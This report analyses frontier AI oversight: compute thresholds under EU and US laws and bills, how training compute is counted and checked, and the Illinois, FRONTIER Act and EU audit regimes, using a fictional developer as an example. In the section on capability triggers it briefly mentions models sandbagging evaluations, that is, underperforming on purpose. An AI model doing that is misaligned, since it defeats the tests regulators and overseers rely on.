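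Combining models raises a similar problem. Suppose a company joins ten models that took 10^25 operations each into a "mixture of experts", a sparse model in which different parts handle different tokens. The total could be counted as 10^25, for one model, or 10^26, for all ten. Erben and colleagues would use the figure for the largest component by default, but they concede that a developer could exploit this to hide compute. If the company instead merged the models into a single set of parameters, Erben and colleagues would add up the compute spent separately on each and count any shared starting model once. The US definitions refer to "the original training run", which implies that there is only one.

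### Where the two thresholds came from

President Biden introduced the first compute threshold in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required companies to notify the government about models above 10^26 operations and to share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but state laws still use the same number. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as largely consistent with one another and, in effect, a national standard.

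| Measure | Compute threshold | Size or cost test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | None | In force |
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Compute costs above $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning | Vetoed in September 2024 |
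| Illinois Act (2026) | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | Signed; audits from January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (US, 2026) | 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Bill |

Neither threshold was based on a finding that models become dangerous at that level of training compute. The researcher Sara Hooker has criticised both as lacking a clear scientific justification, and Erben and colleagues agree that regulators need to explain their reasoning. They think the EU probably chose 10^25 to capture the leading models of the time. The US set its threshold higher, at 10^26, to cover future models. No publicly known model had reached that level when Heim wrote in April 2024.

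Proposals for international agreements vary even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares several, one of which would ban training above 10^24 operations and two of which would ban it above 10^27. The right threshold depends on its purpose, so one chosen for a ban may not suit a law that only requires a developer to hire an auditor.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above the 10^25 threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The US definitions allow neither rebuttal nor designation, so they exclude a model at 9 × 10^25 however capable it is.

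### How many models and how many companies?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has identified 33 public models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train. Only two were above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26, an estimate Epoch labels speculative). The list ends in about mid-2025, so it greatly understates today's total.

A current count is difficult because companies now publish much less about training. In July 2026, the largest training run in Epoch AI's records was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, although the model had been released a year earlier. Epoch also reports that the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would suggest much larger runs by then. Either that growth had slowed sharply or, more likely, companies had trained larger models without publishing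 enough for outsiders to estimate the compute used.

Forecasts suggest that the number of models above a fixed threshold will grow quickly. The central projection in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 are about 10 and 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicts 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148, and 165 above 10^25. Similar growth has already happened at a lower threshold. Epoch AI found only two models above 10^23 in 2020, but developers released more than 40 in 2023 alone.

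These numbers would be a concern for a regulator that had to examine every model. They matter less in Illinois, which requires one audit a year of each large developer, however many models it trains. If ten companies trained eight models each, there would be 80 frontier models but only ten audits a year, although each audit would involve more work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 paper on AI institutions, predicted that only a few companies would be capable of frontier training runs in the coming years, and only once or twice a year.

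Financial tests narrow the group further. Illinois counts the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates for the previous calendar year. Under the FRONTIER Act, which covers the previous 36 months, a large frontier developer is one that has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one, which would face a more demanding outside assessment, has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

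Lakeshore, with $900 million in annual revenue, would count as large under the federal bill if it had spent $1 billion on AI in three years. To count as very large, it would need much higher revenue and spending. Suppose a start-up spends $1.5 billion a year on research, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has earned only $20 million since it was founded. Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act would require it to be audited. Anthropic's draft bill would cover it, because a large research budget is enough under that draft, even without revenue.

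The usual argument for size tests is that they protect small companies from costs they cannot afford. This is a good reason to exempt a university spin-off, but a much weaker reason to exempt a start-up that has raised billions from investors. A revenue test can exempt such a start-up while it has a powerful model but few customers, even though harm could still follow if someone stole the model or the company lost control of it. Spending is a better measure than revenue of whether the company can afford an auditor.

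### Can a dangerous model stay below the threshold?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Suppose efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years (10^26 ÷ 9). A year later it would take about 3.7 × 10^24, below even the EU threshold.

Erben and colleagues reply that a threshold should identify the most advanced models, not track one capability as the compute needed to reproduce it falls. Companies have tended to use efficiency gains to build more capable models instead of saving compute, so new dangers should appear first in the largest models. By the time smaller developers can reproduce a capability, society may have built defences against it. This is a reasonable argument for using compute to get early warning, but a threshold set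 for that purpose offers much less protection against a careless company that reproduces a known dangerous capability with 2 × 10^25 operations. Such a model would be above the EU's threshold, so the EU could act against it, but the Illinois audit requirement would not apply.

The defence also assumes that the most capable models use the most compute, which has not always been true. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, an older and less capable model. Epoch's low-precision estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If both estimates are right, GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, would not have been a frontier model under the US definitions. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller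 rivals such as GPT-5.

Erben and colleagues identified a version of this problem as the one that could defeat compute thresholds altogether. If companies could keep improving an existing model through later training that used little compute, capabilities would rise with little increase in total compute. In 2025 they saw no sign of this. GPT-5 looks like at least a partial example, though one model does not establish a trend. The US definitions reduce the problem by counting later training, so a company that uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning moves closer to the threshold. A developer also needs only one model above 10^26 to be covered. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes any company that "has trained" such a model, so OpenAI would still be covered if it followed a larger model with a smaller one.

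Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a large one, is harder to deal with. If a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and a rival uses its answers to train another with 5 × 10^24, the smaller model may inherit many of the larger one's skills, but the rival's count could leave out almost all the compute that produced them. Erben and colleagues would count the work a teacher model does when it supplies signals specific to the student's training, but not the teacher's own training if it stays unchanged. They would exclude reusable synthetic data because a developer may generate a hundred answers and keep one, and nobody can tell from the finished dataset how much compute went into it.

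Companies can also improve results by letting a finished model work for longer on each question. Erben and colleagues would leave this out of a threshold for developers because it happens later, when the model is used. This seems too generous to companies such as OpenAI, which run their own chatbots and decide how long the models work on each question. The same method does count when it generates material for the model's own training, as with AlphaGo Zero.

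A narrow model, such as one that designs biological sequences, might be dangerous with far less compute than a chatbot. Executive Order 14110 therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, and in April 2024 Heim thought one model had already passed it. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act have no such threshold and cover only general-purpose models. Heim argues that compute thresholds were never meant to address every risk and should be used alongside other rules. That is fair, but it answers the concern about narrow models only if those other rules exist.

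### Capability, spending or the company as a trigger

A capability trigger would deal directly with efficient models and distillation. But scores depend on how testers word the questions, and most benchmarks cover a narrow range of skills. A developer could also make its model underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Erben and colleagues suggest combining several benchmarks to reduce these problems. They also object that capabilities are unknown before training, but this matters less for an annual audit like the one in Illinois, which need not come before any particular run. If the developer ran the tests, however, its own assessment would decide whether it needed an independent audit.

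A trigger based on the cost of a training run is close to a compute threshold, because compute accounts for much of that cost. A cost trigger is harder to administer, since lawmakers have to decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments. Erben and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so a fixed dollar figure would buy about 80% more compute after two years.

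A company's total spending reflects more of its AI development than the training compute of a finished model does. According to Transformer, leading developers use a lot of compute on experiments that compare training methods before they commit to a large run. The 6ND figure for the finished model excludes this compute, although the experiments help explain why a smaller model can match a larger one. The FRONTIER Act defines AI development spending broadly enough to include them, but it covers only developers that meet the compute threshold as well as the spending condition.

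Lawmakers could drop the compute threshold and require audits of any company that spends more than a set amount on AI. Developers would then remain covered however they trained their models. But the law would also cover companies that spend billions on systems for ranking adverts or driving cars, so it would need some test of what the money was for. It would still not cover a small company with a dangerous model.

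The choice of trigger probably makes little difference to whether the largest developers are audited, because they would meet almost any of these criteria. But it can affect which models the auditor examines. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer's framework to apply to each frontier model, and the compliance audit checks the developer against that framework. If the developer also had a very capable model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, it could leave that model out of the framework, and the auditor could report full compliance without having looked at it.

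### Moving the threshold

A fixed threshold becomes less useful as the field changes, but the reasons for changing it conflict. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it, because training an equally dangerous model takes less compute each year. But regulators can examine only a limited number of models, which is a reason to raise the threshold as more are built. Better defences may also justify raising it, by making a once-worrying capability safe enough to ignore.

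The EU Commission can raise or lower its threshold without a new law. The AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons to do so. Heim thinks the reference to hardware is misplaced, because a better chip makes each operation cheaper but does not change how capable a model becomes with a given number of operations.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26, so that regulators could focus on roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing it twice a year. The Commission published their study without endorsing it. Erben and colleagues also considered setting the threshold automatically at one-tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would have been about 5 × 10^25. An automatic threshold would rise as the largest runs grew, but a leading company could influence it by choosing when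 to reveal its largest run.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the official in charge could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The bill requires a review at least every two years, and any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Companies below the thresholds would therefore know that a regulator could not suddenly extend the law to them. But the official must also take into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are mainly a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations became dangerous enough to worry about, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

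The mandatory reviews are also two years apart. If the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, they will be 16 to 25 times as large by the next review. The official could act sooner, but only to reduce the number of companies the law covers.

### Checking the number

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to confirm that a reported compute figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. Outsiders can check compute in principle, and supporters often list this among its advantages.

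An auditor with access to a company's records could check its compute figure quite well. But a company that claims to be below the threshold does not have to hire an auditor, so somebody else has to notice if the claim is wrong.

A regulator could ask for both the 6ND estimate and the hardware estimate and compare them. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a violation. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so this check works best against large lies. A company that used 1.3 × 10^26 operations could report 9 × 10^25 and stay well within that factor of two. A company could also invent two figures that matched.

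Cloud companies have better evidence, because they know how many chips a customer rented and for how long. They could confirm a developer's compute figure without seeing its data or model design. This works less well if the developer owns its data centres, belongs to the same group as the cloud company or divides the work among several providers. It is also harder for European regulators, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

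Finding a run that nobody has declared requires different methods. Governments could make cloud companies identify their largest customers, as banks must do to prevent money laundering. They could also keep a register of large computing clusters and look for unlisted ones through electricity use or satellite images. A third option is to estimate a model's training compute from its performance. When Epoch AI tested this on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. This method might expose a model that performed as though it had used ten times the declared compute, but it could not establish whether a run close to the threshold had crossed it.

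Employees may be the most practical source of information in such cases, because they know which runs took place. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois's whistleblower provisions take effect in January 2027, a year before the audit requirement.

There would be little dispute about whether a company like Lakeshore met the threshold, because running twenty thousand chips for nearly five months leaves invoices, power bills and many witnesses. A company that estimated its own training compute at 9 × 10^25 would be harder to judge. The outcome could depend on whether the estimate included the last round of reinforcement learning, and the company would be the first to decide whether to include it.

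## Which audits are required by law, and which are only proposed or promised?

A developer that crosses a compute threshold must have an outside audit only where a law requires one. In the United States, only Illinois has such a law so far. Elsewhere, outside scrutiny depends mostly on bills that have not passed and on voluntary promises.

### Audit clauses that came and went

Much of the Illinois wording comes from SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of covered models to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026. The auditor would have reported on compliance and internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible had real authority, and the lead auditor would have signed the results.

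Illinois kept most of this list but changed the duties that the auditor checks. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so an auditor would almost certainly have had to judge how dangerous the model was. The Illinois Act has no such prohibition, so a developer can comply with it and still release a risky model, as long as the developer's own framework allows the release and the developer doesn't mislead anyone about the risk.

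Newsom objected mainly to the trigger, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

Legislators in California and New York then tried again with narrower bills. In the summer of 2025, a draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the clause before passing the bill that September. New York's RAISE Act also originally included an annual audit requirement, starting 90 days after a developer first qualified as large.

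Accounts differ on whether New York's law still requires an audit. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that it requires a single audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply. Latham & Watkins found nothing comparable to the Illinois audit in New York law, and Davis Wright Tremaine lists the audit among the features Illinois added to the template it shares with California and New York's amended Act. The law firms are probably right, and the idea of a single audit may come from the timing clause in the earlier draft.

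### What the Illinois audit covers

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois Act on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. The enacted audit provisions match those in the engrossed bill, the version that one chamber had passed earlier.

From January 2027, every large frontier developer operating in Illinois must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency each year and pay a share of the scheme's running costs. The agency will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so a year before the first audits, the public should be able to see which companies accept that they must be audited. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is too little to matter to a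 company with revenue above $500 million.

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which covers the framework and also requires developers to publish transparency reports and send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments. The section also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Lakeshore's chief executive told a conference that its model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, but the company's own tests suggested otherwise, an auditor would have to consider that statement, although the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

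The Act is much less demanding about what the framework contains. A framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights and risks from internal use, but the Act sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company has addressed hacking ability whether it tests the model with twenty easy puzzles or builds realistic networks for it to attack. The auditor can recommend better ways to ensure compliance but has no mandate to say that the thresholds are too high.

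The first audits may also have little to examine, because the duty to have and follow a framework begins on January 1, 2028, the same day as the audit duty. If Lakeshore had already been a large developer and had hired an auditor that month, the auditor could have reviewed a year of transparency reports but only a few weeks of compliance with the framework rule. Most large developers already publish frameworks because California requires them, but a company that ignored its framework in November 2027 would not have broken the Illinois rule.

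### The report and who reads it

The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has appointed senior people to be responsible and given them enough power
- the names of the people who worked on the audit
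- the auditor's procedures for handling conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have
- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The Act does not define "substantially". Suppose Lakeshore promised to finish its tests before each of eight releases and finished one set three days late. One auditor might report substantial compliance with one material deviation, while another might consider the delay too small to mention. Auditors will have to agree on how to treat such cases, or reports on different companies won't be comparable.

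The developer makes its own redactions to the report, then publishes it with a high-level summary within 30 days. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

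The state also receives the redacted copy. The agency and the Attorney General can request access to the report, but the Act permits the same redactions when they do. The officials who enforce the law may therefore never see the most important findings. The Act is not entirely consistent here, because another provision exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, which suggests that the drafters expected officials to obtain some. If the Attorney General sued, the court could presumably order the developer to hand over the full report.

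The Act does not require the auditor to contact the state directly. An auditor who found a serious lapse in the first week would report it to the developer, and the state might learn of it months later from a redacted document.

### Penalties and incentives

A developer that fails to have an audit or publish a required document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, or breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can bring the case. Lakeshore has $900 million in annual revenue, so the maximum first penalty would be about 0.1% of that. It might worry more about damage to its reputation.

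Failing to follow the framework is a violation, so an audit report that describes departures from it would give the Attorney General a list of possible violations, even though a critical report is not itself one. This gives developers a reason to promise less. Lakeshore can breach a commitment to test every model for two weeks with outside experts in several ways, but if it commits only to "appropriate testing", an auditor will struggle to find a breach. The Act's only deterrent to weakening a framework is that the developer must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

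### When a federal audit would count in Illinois

Illinois has also provided for a possible similar federal scheme. The state agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that developers can follow instead of the Illinois rules. To qualify, the federal rules must be at least as strict on incident reporting and aim to address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. They must also require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, with equivalent or stricter requirements.

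A developer that chose this route would declare its choice to the agency. Illinois would then treat compliance with the federal rules as compliance with its own Act, and a breach of them as a breach of the Act. The developer would avoid the cost of a second audit but would still be subject to state enforcement.

No federal rule requires such audits yet, so the agency has nothing to recognise on this ground. Because the provision covers only federal rules, a developer that has had an outside evaluation under the European code would still need its Illinois audit, although it could give the auditor the results of that evaluation.

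### The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would require large frontier developers to have an annual compliance audit. Very large ones would also need continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO).

The compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. The report has almost the same contents, and the developer again has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit is narrower, though, because the auditor would assess the developer only against its own framework and would not have to decide whether the developer had misled the public or published adequate transparency reports.

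However, the frameworks themselves might be stronger, because a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements for them within 180 days of the bill becoming law. If those requirements included realistic tests of hacking ability, Lakeshore could not pass an audit by following a framework that promised only easy puzzles. The audit's value would depend heavily on these regulations, which nobody has written.

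A developer that redacted its published report would also have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. State attorneys general could choose to receive some of the reports and could sue. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, so a developer that published its audit report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million.

### Continuing assessment of the largest developers

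For very large developers, the IVO assesses whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which it defines as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO has to consider the probability and size of both the benefits and the risk.

This calculation depends heavily on the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a model is likely to bring $40 billion in benefits and could cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. If the chance of the catastrophe is 0.1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently measure the probability well enough to tell 0.1% from 1%. The trial with 153 novices could not even establish whether AI helped them in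 the laboratory. In practice, an IVO would probably judge whether the safeguards met good professional standards, which the regulations would have to specify. The definition also lets large benefits justify a large risk, which critics of the industry may find hard to accept.

The IVO would choose how often to report, but at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold the finished report back or prepare its response before officials saw it. If an IVO delivered a report on March 1, the rest of the process would run as follows:

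- By March 15, the developer tells the IVO how it has responded or will respond to the recommendations.
- Within seven days of receiving that answer, and so by March 22 at the latest, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate.
- By March 31, the developer sends the Under Secretary its own report, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment.

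If an IVO concluded that a previous favourable finding no longer held, for example because a model had developed an unexpected skill, it would have to report this within seven days. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment after a serious incident or a major change to a model. The Illinois audit has no equivalent of either provision.

The bill is less clear about developers that reject the IVO's advice. It penalises developers for refusing access, missing deadlines or misrepresenting their response, but not directly for failing to carry out a recommendation, although the regulations could specify when corrective action is compulsory. A developer could therefore reply on time that it disagreed, and the IVO's critical opinion would go to the government.

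An IVO that found a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order, the government's strongest response, to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, with the possibility of renewal. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison. For risks that are serious but not imminent, the bill relies mostly on publicity and on whatever the regulations add.

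The assessments would also start slowly. A developer's duty would begin a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO able to take a client, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. If no organisation obtained a licence, the duty would never begin. If the bill became law in July 2027 and the first licence followed in March 2028, the largest developers would have until March 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until September 2029.

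### What happens to the bill in January

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is unlikely to become law in its original form. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, and it was still pending there in early September. Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

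This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. A member can introduce the same text in the next Congress, but it receives a new number and has to go through committee again.

Representative Obernolte said that House Republicans hoped to approve a summer AI bill before the new Congress begins, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. He probably didn't mean the FRONTIER Act, because the bill Vedomosti describes would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, and the FRONTIER Act has no such provision. The description fits the broader Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan published as a draft in June. That draft also provided for IVOs and would have restricted state laws for three years, according to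 Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The Senate would also have to pass the bill in the few weeks before the new Congress begins.

Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's main Democratic sponsor, is rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would add audit and disclosure requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan published an outline on November 19 but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

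The most important change for Illinois concerns preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law. The original bill would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including third-party audits. This would probably end the Illinois audit requirement, perhaps before the first audit took place. The sponsors presented the restriction as part of a bargain, and Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes it as matching the functions that federal law would take over. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Peters, another sponsor, praised having uniform standards instead of fifty different sets.

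Under Trahan's outline, federal law would be a floor and states could keep more protective rules, but it may be hard to say which rules are more protective. The federal bill would require a deeper examination of the largest developers than Illinois does, but Illinois would cover some companies that the bill leaves out. For example, a developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $700 million on AI over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill. A developer covered by both could try to satisfy them with one audit, because Illinois has a provision for recognising equivalent federal audits.

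Democrats will control both chambers in January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. This makes a vote on a federal audit requirement more likely, but most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for compulsory risk frameworks but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. Trahan's bill may also have competition. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

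The Illinois audit requirement could be challenged in court even if Congress does nothing. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but a successful lawsuit could stop Illinois from enforcing the requirement.

### California's rules for auditors

California's two laws of September 2026 cover AI auditors in general (AB 1405) and independent verification organizations (SB 813). Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor or a verification organization, and neither does Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26.

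Such rules can still matter, because a hospital choosing an AI system or an insurer considering whether to cover a developer might ask for a report from a state-recognised auditor. California could also require audits later without first having to create an auditing profession. But careless companies have the most reason not to commission a report.

### Outside evaluation in Europe

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave badly. Providers may use their own staff for this. The European Commission may also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if it lacks the information to judge compliance or needs to investigate a systemic risk. Unlike a regular audit, this evaluation happens only when the Commission decides to use its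 power.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to testing them internally. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if it can show that the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early enough for qualified evaluators and found none. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a suitable search. The exception for failed searches is understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it could let companies avoid outside evaluation by offering evaluators unattractive terms.

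An outside evaluation under the code covers a model and its risks. The evaluator might find that the model gives useful advice on making a toxin, but not check whether the company followed its own release procedure. The Illinois audit covers the company's conduct, so an auditor might confirm every step of that procedure without testing the model. The code also calls for a review, at least once a year, of whether the signatory's framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, but the signatory can carry out that review itself.

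A developer that refuses to sign must still show some other way that it meets its duties under the AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, 3% would be $300 million, a hundred times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

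### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty, so a signatory could give its auditor a narrow assignment, or delay appointing one, without penalty under the accord. A company that publicly and falsely claimed to have been audited might face action for deceiving consumers, but this would enforce the promise only indirectly. The accord also does not meet the Illinois conditions for recognition, because it does not require anyone to undergo an audit.

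In practice, it may mainly give companies and auditors some experience before 2028. It also weakens one argument against compulsory audits, because companies that have agreed to use an external auditor will find it harder to claim that outsiders cannot safely do the work.

### Would a good audit protect a developer in court?

In Illinois, a favourable audit report gives the developer no immunity, and the Act leaves other legal duties and remedies in place. Someone injured by a model could not sue for a breach of the Act, which creates no private right to sue, but could still sue under ordinary negligence law.

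In such a case, if the published report described tests that the developer had promised and skipped, the injured person's lawyers would use it to show carelessness. A developer with a clean report would present it as evidence of reasonable care. Courts do not usually treat compliance with a statutory minimum as proof of reasonable care, and an Illinois report would be especially weak evidence because it shows mainly that the developer did what it had promised. A developer that expects its opponents in court to read the report also has a reason to put less in writing during the audit and to dispute every finding.

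An early draft of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage if an approved private body had certified the model. Supporters saw this as a way to encourage developers to seek scrutiny without requiring it. But people harmed by a certified model could have lost their claims because of a certifier's mistake, and developers would have looked for the body most likely to approve their models.

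Under the FRONTIER Act, people who suffered losses from a catastrophe could not sue a licensed IVO that had assessed the model, but the developer would not get this protection. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a model caused a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property and hurt nobody, the owners could not sue the IVO even if it had deliberately ignored the danger. Auditors who do the simpler compliance audits would not receive this immunity.

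There is a reasonable case for giving assessors some protection from lawsuits, because a single catastrophe could cost far more than they could pay or insure against, and few organisations might take the work without a limit. But an organisation that cannot be sued has less reason to be careful, so the bill relies on licensing instead. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified did not meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. This would encourage IVOs to report problems, but they might also recommend every conceivable precaution to avoid blame for missing one.

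| Measure and status in December 2026 | Trigger | Duty | Frequency | Who receives the result | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act (law; audits from January 2028) | Model above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Independent compliance audit | Every year | Developer; redacted copy to the state and the public | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
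| FRONTIER Act, large developers (bill) | Model above 10^26 operations; over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Independent audit of compliance with the framework | Every year | Developer; unredacted copy to the Under Secretary; redacted copy to the public | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (bill) | As above, but revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed IVO | Reports at least every six months | Under Secretary and developer at the same time; redacted copy to the public | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders for imminent risks |
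| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Signing the safety chapter and having a model with systemic risk | Independent external evaluation, with two exceptions | For each new model, unless an exception applies | Developer, which reports to the Commission's AI Office | None for breaking the code; fines for breaching the AI Act |
| AB 1405 and SB 813, California (law) | A decision to act as an auditor or verification organisation | Rules for the auditor; no duty on developers to have an audit | None for developers | No compulsory audit report | None for a developer that has no audit |
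| White House Accord (voluntary) | Signing the accord | External auditor, internal controls and a board committee | None set by law | None set by law | None |

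## What would auditors examine, and how much access do they need?

Suppose Lakeshore, the made-up developer, tests each new model's hacking ability on 20 practice networks. Its framework requires extra safeguards for any model that breaks into at least 18 of them. The latest model breaks into 15. Lakeshore runs the tests on time, records the results honestly, obtains the approvals its framework requires and releases the model without extra safeguards.

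A compliance auditor would find nothing wrong, because Lakeshore did what it had promised. An auditor assessing adequacy would probably fail the company, because a model that can break into 15 realistic networks could already help a criminal gang a great deal. A company can also breach its framework without creating much risk. Lakeshore would have done so if it had set the threshold at three networks and released a model that broke into only one, but had forgotten to get a required signature.

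A compliance auditor can use the developer's own framework as the standard, but an adequacy assessor has to find one elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues suggest drawing on regulations, international standards and industry practice, with experts filling the gaps for new risks. They concede that no generally accepted criteria are yet detailed enough for frontier AI. Two competent assessors might therefore disagree about whether Lakeshore's threshold should be 5 or 12, although both would probably reject 18.

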